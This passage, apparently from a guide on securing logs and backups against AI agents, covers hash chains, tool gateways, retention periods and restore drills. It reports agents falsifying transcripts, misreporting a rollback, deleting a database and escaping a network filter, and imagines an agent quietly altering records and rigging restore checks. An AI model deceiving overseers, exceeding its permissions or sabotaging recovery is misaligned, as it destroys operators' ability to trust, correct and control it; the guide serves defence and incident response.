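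Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the intruder deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining log ends at 75 and needs no other changes, because entries 1 and 2 were already a valid log before the agent touched the backup job. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that design genomes, makes the same point about that system's log. To detect missing entries at the end, the person checking the log needs the final hash and the number of entries from a source other than the log.

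The toy hash has only 100 possible values, so a forger could soon find a false record with the matching value. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2^256 possible values, far too many for trial and error.

### Erase the key after every entry

An intruder can recalculate a plain hash chain because anyone can use the hash function. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, added a secret key that changes after every entry. The server and a trusted machine elsewhere both start with the same key, A(1). For each entry, the server then takes three steps:

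1. It calculates the entry's hash, as before.
2. It uses the current key to calculate a tag for that hash. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key.
3. It puts the key through a hash function to get the next one, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and permanently erases the old key.

A hash function is easy to calculate forwards but practically impossible to reverse. An intruder who takes over the server after entry 4 finds A(5) and can work out A(6), but not A(3) or A(4). The intruder can still change record 3 and recalculate the hashes, but can't produce matching tags for entries 3 and 4. The trusted machine kept A(1), so it can calculate the correct tags and will detect the change.

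The verifier has to check every tag, though. Ma and Tsudik point out that the intruder could change record 3, recalculate the chain and then use A(5) to add a fifth record with a valid tag. A verifier that checked only the newest tag would not detect the change.

The changing key does not fully solve the problem of missing final entries either. If the intruder deletes entries 3 and 4 and writes nothing more, the tags on the first two entries are still valid, and the log looks as if nothing else happened that night. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme ends each finished log with a closing entry that an intruder can't forge at an earlier point, but this doesn't help while the log is still open.

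Ma and Tsudik instead merge each new tag into one combined tag for the whole log and erase the separate tags. An intruder who deletes entries 3 and 4 can't remove their contribution from the combined tag, so the shortened log fails the check. However, checking a single entry requires checking the entire log.

Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They write that a machine that always has a reliable connection can simply send every entry to the trusted machine. Most company servers have such a connection, so immediate forwarding probably provides most of the protection. The changing key is most useful for records that pile up on the server when the connection fails.

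Cryptographic methods can make deletion of log entries detectable but can't prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey say that prevention requires something an intruder can't erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, and mention an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Immutable storage is more practical for a company with millions of records.

### Keep the latest hash elsewhere

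A company can also give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside its control. In the example, it would report "four entries, ending in 45". The altered log ends in 16 and the shortened one has two entries, so neither would match this record. If the company does this every hour, an intruder who controls the whole log system can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection.

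The outsider could be an accountant who receives an automatic email, or a commercial timestamping service. Some systems use a public blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation controls. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events when publishing one hash for every 100 events. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party. A company that only wants to find a clean copy usually doesn't need to prove anything to anyone else.

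On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the vulnerable methods, so companies should plan to move their log signatures to the post-quantum standards, starting with logs they may need to rely on for years.

### Record agents from outside their machines

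The software that runs a model's commands, often called a harness, usually writes the log of what the agent did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain makes such a log trustworthy. They modified a harness to write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the logs after the harness wrote them.

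The researchers had also kept a separate record, outside the harness, of the messages the harness exchanged with the model and the programs it started. Comparing the logs with this record exposed all 28 false logs. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so the results may not hold for an agent that works for days.

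None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps an independent record of this kind. Without one, logs can omit tool calls even when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs. It rejected some of the model's replies, often because they contained several tool calls at once, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

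Reading a log carefully is a poor way to detect alterations compared with checking it against a second record. When tested, one AI model noticed 49% of altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of unaltered ones. Panels of three people noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

A company can create a second record by putting a gateway between the agent and its tools, on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. The agent has to send each command to the gateway, which records the request and allows or refuses it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, built such a gateway and tested it with two agent products. When the products' built-in tools were still on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

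The company therefore has to switch off the agent's other tools and block its direct network connections. Keeping passwords on the gateway also helps, because the agent then has none to use elsewhere. To test the setup, an administrator can try a harmless command from the agent's machine without going through the gateway. If the command works, the gateway's log may be incomplete.

The table combines the main items that Bindschaedler and colleagues and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommend recording for each tool call.

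| What to record | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| The agent's identity, and the person or agent that gave it the task | Who acted, and on whose behalf |
| The requested command, including its exact target | Which backup or database the agent meant to change |
| The rule or person that allowed it | Whether anyone approved this particular action |
| The command that ran, and its result | Whether the deletion succeeded |
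| The documents and tool results the agent had used | Whether a planted instruction may have prompted it |
| The versions of the agent's software and tools | Whether an update may have caused the problem |

In tests on mostly simulated work, Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. An agent that made 10,000 tool calls a day would add about 5 megabytes to the log each day, not counting long documents or results.

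Each agent also needs its own identity. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail server shows four from the same account. The signature is valid, yet an auditor can't tell whether the agent or a person sent the fourth email, because they share the account. In a draft NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose linking agents' actions to separate non-human identities. They also ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof, so official guidance on this is still at an early stage.

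Investigators should treat an agent's own account as a lead, not as evidence. Replit's agent wrongly said that a rollback could not restore the data, and some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in their transcripts. If an agent's log contains a user's approval to delete a backup, the company should look for the matching approval in a system the agent doesn't control.

Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the model's written reasoning from their log, partly for privacy. That may be too strict when a company suspects misalignment, since Wijk and colleagues learned from recorded reasoning why OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. A company could store the reasoning separately and label it as the agent's own words.

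### What a tamper-proof log can miss

None of these methods ensures that an entry is true. Once intruders control a server, they can make it record whatever they want, and the hash chain then protects the false entries along with the true ones. If an agent uses an employee's stolen password, the log will record its actions under the employee's name.

Records from several places make a false entry easier to catch. In another experiment by Dai and colleagues, the harness wrote in its log, and told the model, that a failed test had passed. The outside record of messages contained the same false result, but the separate record of programs showed that the test had failed. Hugging Face's investigators also learned more by matching their own logs with the agents' logs.

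The methods also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao shows that this makes it harder to clear an agent than to catch one. A single reliable entry from the storage system can prove that an agent deleted a backup. The company needs a complete log from a point that every deletion must pass through to prove that the agent never did. Without such a log, the records could look the same whether or not the agent had deleted something.

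The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A company could therefore comply with a log written entirely by the agent's own harness and still be unable to check what the agent did to the company's backups.

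## Finding a clean copy and rehearsing a restore without the agent

Backup software copies whatever it finds, including files that ransomware has encrypted, as in REDLab's tests. If an agent has changed a supplier's bank details, the next backup will contain the false ones, and a lock will protect that copy as it would a good one.

Plausible changes are much harder to find than encrypted files, which won't open. A hotel booking moved by a day or a discount raised to 40% looks like ordinary work and restores without an error. An extra administrator account is worse, because restoring it lets the intruder back in. Changes like these would also suit a misaligned agent, since they barely raise its chance of discovery.

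### How far back the copies must reach

A company can recover from tampering only if it still has a copy from before the tampering began:

*retention period > dwell time + time to decide*

The time to decide matters because old copies keep expiring while staff investigate. Companies that make copies infrequently should also add the gap between copies, because with monthly copies, the newest clean one could already be almost a month old when the tampering starts.

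The table applies this to several kinds of break-in, assuming monthly copies and ten days to decide. The 14-day and 122-day figures come from Mandiant's 2025 cases, and the BRICKSTORM average comes from Google Cloud.

| Kind of break-in | Dwell time | Retention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 9 days (median) | 49 days |
| All cases | 14 days (median) | 54 days |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) | 162 days |
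| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) | 162 days |
| BRICKSTORM espionage | 393 days (average) | 433 days |

These retention periods are minimums, because a company that planned around a median would be too late in about half of all cases. The median for all cases was 11 days a year earlier, and Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and the North Korean workers.

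These figures describe people, and there may not yet be enough cases to calculate a typical dwell time for misaligned agents. The North Korean workers are perhaps the closest comparison. They get remote jobs under false identities, so they have valid credentials and do real work, as an agent would. If agents are as hard to catch as these workers, a company that keeps 30 days of backups will often have no clean copy.

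### An agent that tampers for 160 days

Suppose the hotel chain's agent starts work on day 0, begins altering bookings on day 20 and is still doing so when staff discover it on day 180. The dwell time is 160 days.

If the chain keeps thirty daily copies, the oldest is from day 151. By then the agent had been altering bookings for more than four months, so none of the thirty is clean. The 35-day lock that would protect the chain from most accidents wouldn't preserve a clean copy either.

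If the chain also keeps monthly copies for a year, it has copies from days 0, 30, 60 and so on, but only the copy from day 0 is clean. Restoring it would lose 180 days of work, including 20 days from before the tampering started. With weekly copies, the chain could go back to day 14 and lose 166 days instead.

The chain can recover much more by replaying records that the agent could not alter. Suppose it takes 200 bookings a day and sends a daily log of database changes to locked storage. It can safely replay the log for the first 20 days. After that, the log includes the agent's false changes, so the chain needs another source, such as its payment company, which has records of 90% of the bookings.

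| Recovery so far | Bookings still missing |
|---|---|
| Restore the copy from day 0 | 36,000 |
| Replay the locked log for the first 20 days | 32,000 |
| Add later bookings from the payment company's records | 3,200 |

The final loss amounts to 16 days of bookings instead of 180. Payment records may omit details such as the room type, so staff would still have to check confirmation emails or contact guests.

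Replaying the whole log would reproduce the tampered database. The chain could instead keep the live database and reverse only the agent's changes. That is faster and loses less work, but it requires a complete log of what the agent did, including anything it did through other accounts.

If the chain kept one of the weekly backup disks from each month for a year, it would have the old copies it needs. For espionage as long-running as the BRICKSTORM campaign, it would need to keep one or two disks for longer.

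### What has to come back besides the data

A company that runs AI agents has more to restore than its documents and databases.

| What to restore | Why | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Data, including the agent's stored notes | The business runs on it | The notes may contain instructions that restart the harmful behaviour |
| Code | The company's programs need it | The agent may have written or changed it |
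| Model weights | To go back to an earlier version of the model | The earlier version may have the same unwanted aim |
| Training data | To retrain if no version of the model is trustworthy | Altered examples could teach the new model the same behaviour |
| Tool settings | They control what the agent can do | Old settings may bring back permissions the company has since removed |
| Keys | To open encrypted backups | The agent may have copied them |
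| Restore software | To read the backups | The agent may have altered it |

Most companies rent their models, so they have no weights or training data to back up. They should record which version each agent uses and check whether the provider still offers the previous one. Companies that train their own models need locked copies of the weights and training data, especially because criminals have already targeted model files.

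The company has to keep old decryption keys for as long as it keeps the backups that need them, but it should replace any key or password that the agent could have used to sign in.

### Restore software the agent wrote

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a program can contain a trap that does not appear in its source code. His example was a compiler, the program that turns code people can read into instructions a computer can run. The attack has three steps:

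1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both changes to the new version.
3. Compile this altered compiler once, then remove both changes from its source code.

The source code now looks clean, so reading it won't reveal the trap, but the altered compiler will insert the trap into every new compiler it builds from that code. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

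An agent that maintains a company's software tools would be well placed to tamper with its restores. It could write a restore program that recovers everything correctly but also adds an administrator account. If the same agent wrote the program that checks the restore, it could make the check ignore the extra account, and monthly test restores would keep passing.

A simpler and more likely problem is a long restore script that the agent wrote and nobody has read, which may contain a mistake or depend on a service that only the agent knows how to run.

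The company can protect itself by storing the backup vendor's original installer, saved before the agent had access, on the same offline disk as the backups. Old software may have known flaws, so staff should run it on a machine with no network connection. They can also restore the same backup with two different tools and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one tool is wrong, but matching results are good evidence of a correct restore only if the agent had no access to either tool.

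### The drill in order

1. Stop the agent, including its scheduled jobs and any other copies of it that are running.
2. Revoke its credentials, along with any others in the inventory that it could reach.
3. Freeze deletions so that no backup or log expires during the investigation.
4. Choose a copy that probably predates the tampering.
5. Check that copy on a machine with no network connection.
6. Restore it onto clean machines that the agent has never controlled.
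7. Compare the restored data with records from outside the agent's reach.
8. Reconnect the systems a few at a time, and leave the agent off until someone has worked out why it misbehaved.

Stopping the agent comes before revoking its credentials because a persistent agent may look for another password when one stops working. New Zealand's NCSC advises first finding out how far an intruder has got, which also makes sense for an agent that may have copied itself elsewhere. But if the company knows where the agent is running, waiting mostly gives the agent more time to do damage.

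Whoever is on duty should be allowed to freeze deletions without asking anyone, because the company could lose its last clean copy if the freeze is delayed by even a day. A false alarm only uses some extra storage.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published figures for the first step. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system in which detectors examine a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

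On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

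OpenAI's November measures deal with that weakness. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. If Control Room goes down, model output stops too. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job, and under the August limits that decision could take an hour. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. A fast stop limits how much an agent can destroy, but it doesn't remove the need for a backup the agent can't delete.

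Most companies can't switch off a model at its provider, but they can shut down the software that runs its commands. They can also copy Control Room's most useful feature: if an agent's commands go through a gateway, the gateway should refuse all of them whenever it loses contact with the off switch.

### Choosing a copy and checking it

The logs may not show exactly when the tampering started, so the company has to weigh lost work against the risk of restoring tampered data. Suppose each day of lost work costs $10,000 and restoring a tampered copy would cost $2 million. Investigators think a nine-day-old copy has a 20% chance of containing tampered data, and a 30-day-old copy has a 2% chance.

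| Copy | Lost work | Expected cost of tampering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days old | $90,000 | $400,000 | $490,000 |
| 30 days old | $300,000 | $40,000 | $340,000 |

The older copy is the better choice, even though it loses three more weeks of work. If a check could reduce the newer copy's risk to 5%, its total would fall to $190,000, making it the better choice.

Once staff know what the tampering looks like, they can find the newest clean copy by checking the middle one, then searching the newer half the same way if that copy is clean, or the older half if it is not. This takes at most nine checks for a year of daily copies and four for twelve monthly ones. It works only if the damage, once it appears, is present in every later copy, so an agent that sometimes undid its changes could mislead staff.

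Checking a random sample of records detects widespread damage well. If an agent has altered 1% of the records, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered record. But if it has altered only five records out of 100,000, the same sample has about a 1.5% chance of including one. For payments, permissions and administrator accounts, staff should compare every record with an outside source, such as bank statements or a signed staff list.

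A matching digest isn't enough, because someone may have calculated it from data that was already wrong.

### When the copies survive and the machines don't

In October 2023, the ransomware group Rhysida attacked the British Library, the UK's national library, copying about 600 gigabytes of files, encrypting data and destroying servers. The British Library's *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024) explains that the library still had secure copies of its digital collections but no suitable machines to restore them to. The report describes the destruction of the servers as the most damaging part of the attack.

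The Library did not confirm that it had found usable backups until December. It expected to finish rebuilding its infrastructure in mid-April 2024, nearly six months after the attack, and only then to begin restoring systems and data in phases. It had to validate each dataset before restoring it.

The Library could not restore some of its software, either because the vendor no longer supported it or because it would not run on the new, more secure machines. The Library says recovery would take so long mainly because it relied on old systems. Its finance and payroll systems, which ran in the cloud, kept working throughout.

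The Library does not know exactly when the attackers got in, because they deleted logs and destroyed servers. The first sign of them came late on 25 October, three days before the main attack. Monitoring software blocked some suspicious activity soon afterwards. Staff investigated, found nothing obviously malicious, reset a password and unblocked the account. The Library now believes the attackers were exploring its network.

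The British Library restored a searchable version of its main catalogue after 11 weeks, but the electronic publications it had received by law took nearly two and a half years to return. *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026) announced their return on 9 April 2026, when the UK Web Archive and journal issues published after October 2023 were still unavailable.

A company could avoid much of this delay by deciding in advance where it would restore its most important systems. It could keep a few spare machines, or set up an empty cloud account with a separate login and enough capacity. It should then try installing each program there from scratch. Any program that won't install would probably be missing after a real attack, and the company could replace it beforehand. The Library also advises others to practise for losing all their systems at once, as well as for individual failures.

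### Who does the work without the agent?

Stopping an agent may also leave the company without its most productive administrator. If several agents use the same model, the company may have to stop them all, since they could share the same fault.

This dependence is growing. OpenAI (2026) built a new system to store its code because its coding agent, Codex, makes so much development possible. The company also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If people stop doing this work, they may not be able to take over in an emergency.

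A company can estimate before a drill how long its staff would take to restore everything. Suppose it has 40 systems, each needs six hours of a person's time to restore, and four administrators can each work eight hours a day. Restoring everything would take seven and a half days. If the business can survive only two days without its systems, the administrators have time to restore ten of them. Managers should choose those ten in advance and plan how to operate without the other thirty.

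Working without them can be slow. British Library staff used pen and paper for weeks, according to Digital Humanities Now's *British Library boss* (2026). Times Higher Education's *How the British Library cyberattack disrupted research* reports that readers who ordered items on paper routinely waited two hours.

Another AI model could read logs, compare copies and suggest commands for a person to run. It should preferably come from a different developer, which makes it less likely to share the agent's faults. The company should test it beforehand to avoid the refusals that Hugging Face's responders encountered.

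### Pass marks for a drill

Before the drill, someone outside the recovery team should make ten small changes to a test copy of the data and write down the date of the first one. The organiser then tells the team only that an agent may have altered some records. All the company's agents, including the assistants on the team's laptops, stay off until the drill ends.

These pass marks would be reasonable for the hotel chain. A hospital would need a much faster restore.

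| Step | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent | None of its commands run five minutes after the decision |
| Revoke credentials | Every credential within its reach fails when someone tries it |
| Freeze deletions | No backup or log expires after the first 15 minutes |
| Choose a copy | The team picks the newest copy from before the first planted change |
| Check it offline | The team finds all ten changes in the later copies |
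| Restore | The booking system works on clean machines within 48 hours |
| Compare | At least 90% of the lost bookings are back, and the payment totals match |
| Reconnect | No old password, token or unexpected account works |

The hotel chain should set separate data-loss targets for accidents and tampering. It can reasonably expect to lose no more than a day of bookings after a disk failure. No backup schedule could guarantee that after months of tampering, so the tampering target has to depend on how much the team can recover from outside records.

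The team should include at least one person who has never done the restore before. Even if the restore finishes in time, the drill has failed if that person can't follow the instructions without asking a colleague, because the colleague could be on holiday when the company needs a real restore. It has also failed if anyone needs to turn the agent back on to look up a password or fix a script. After either failure, the team should write down the missing information and repeat that step within a week or two.
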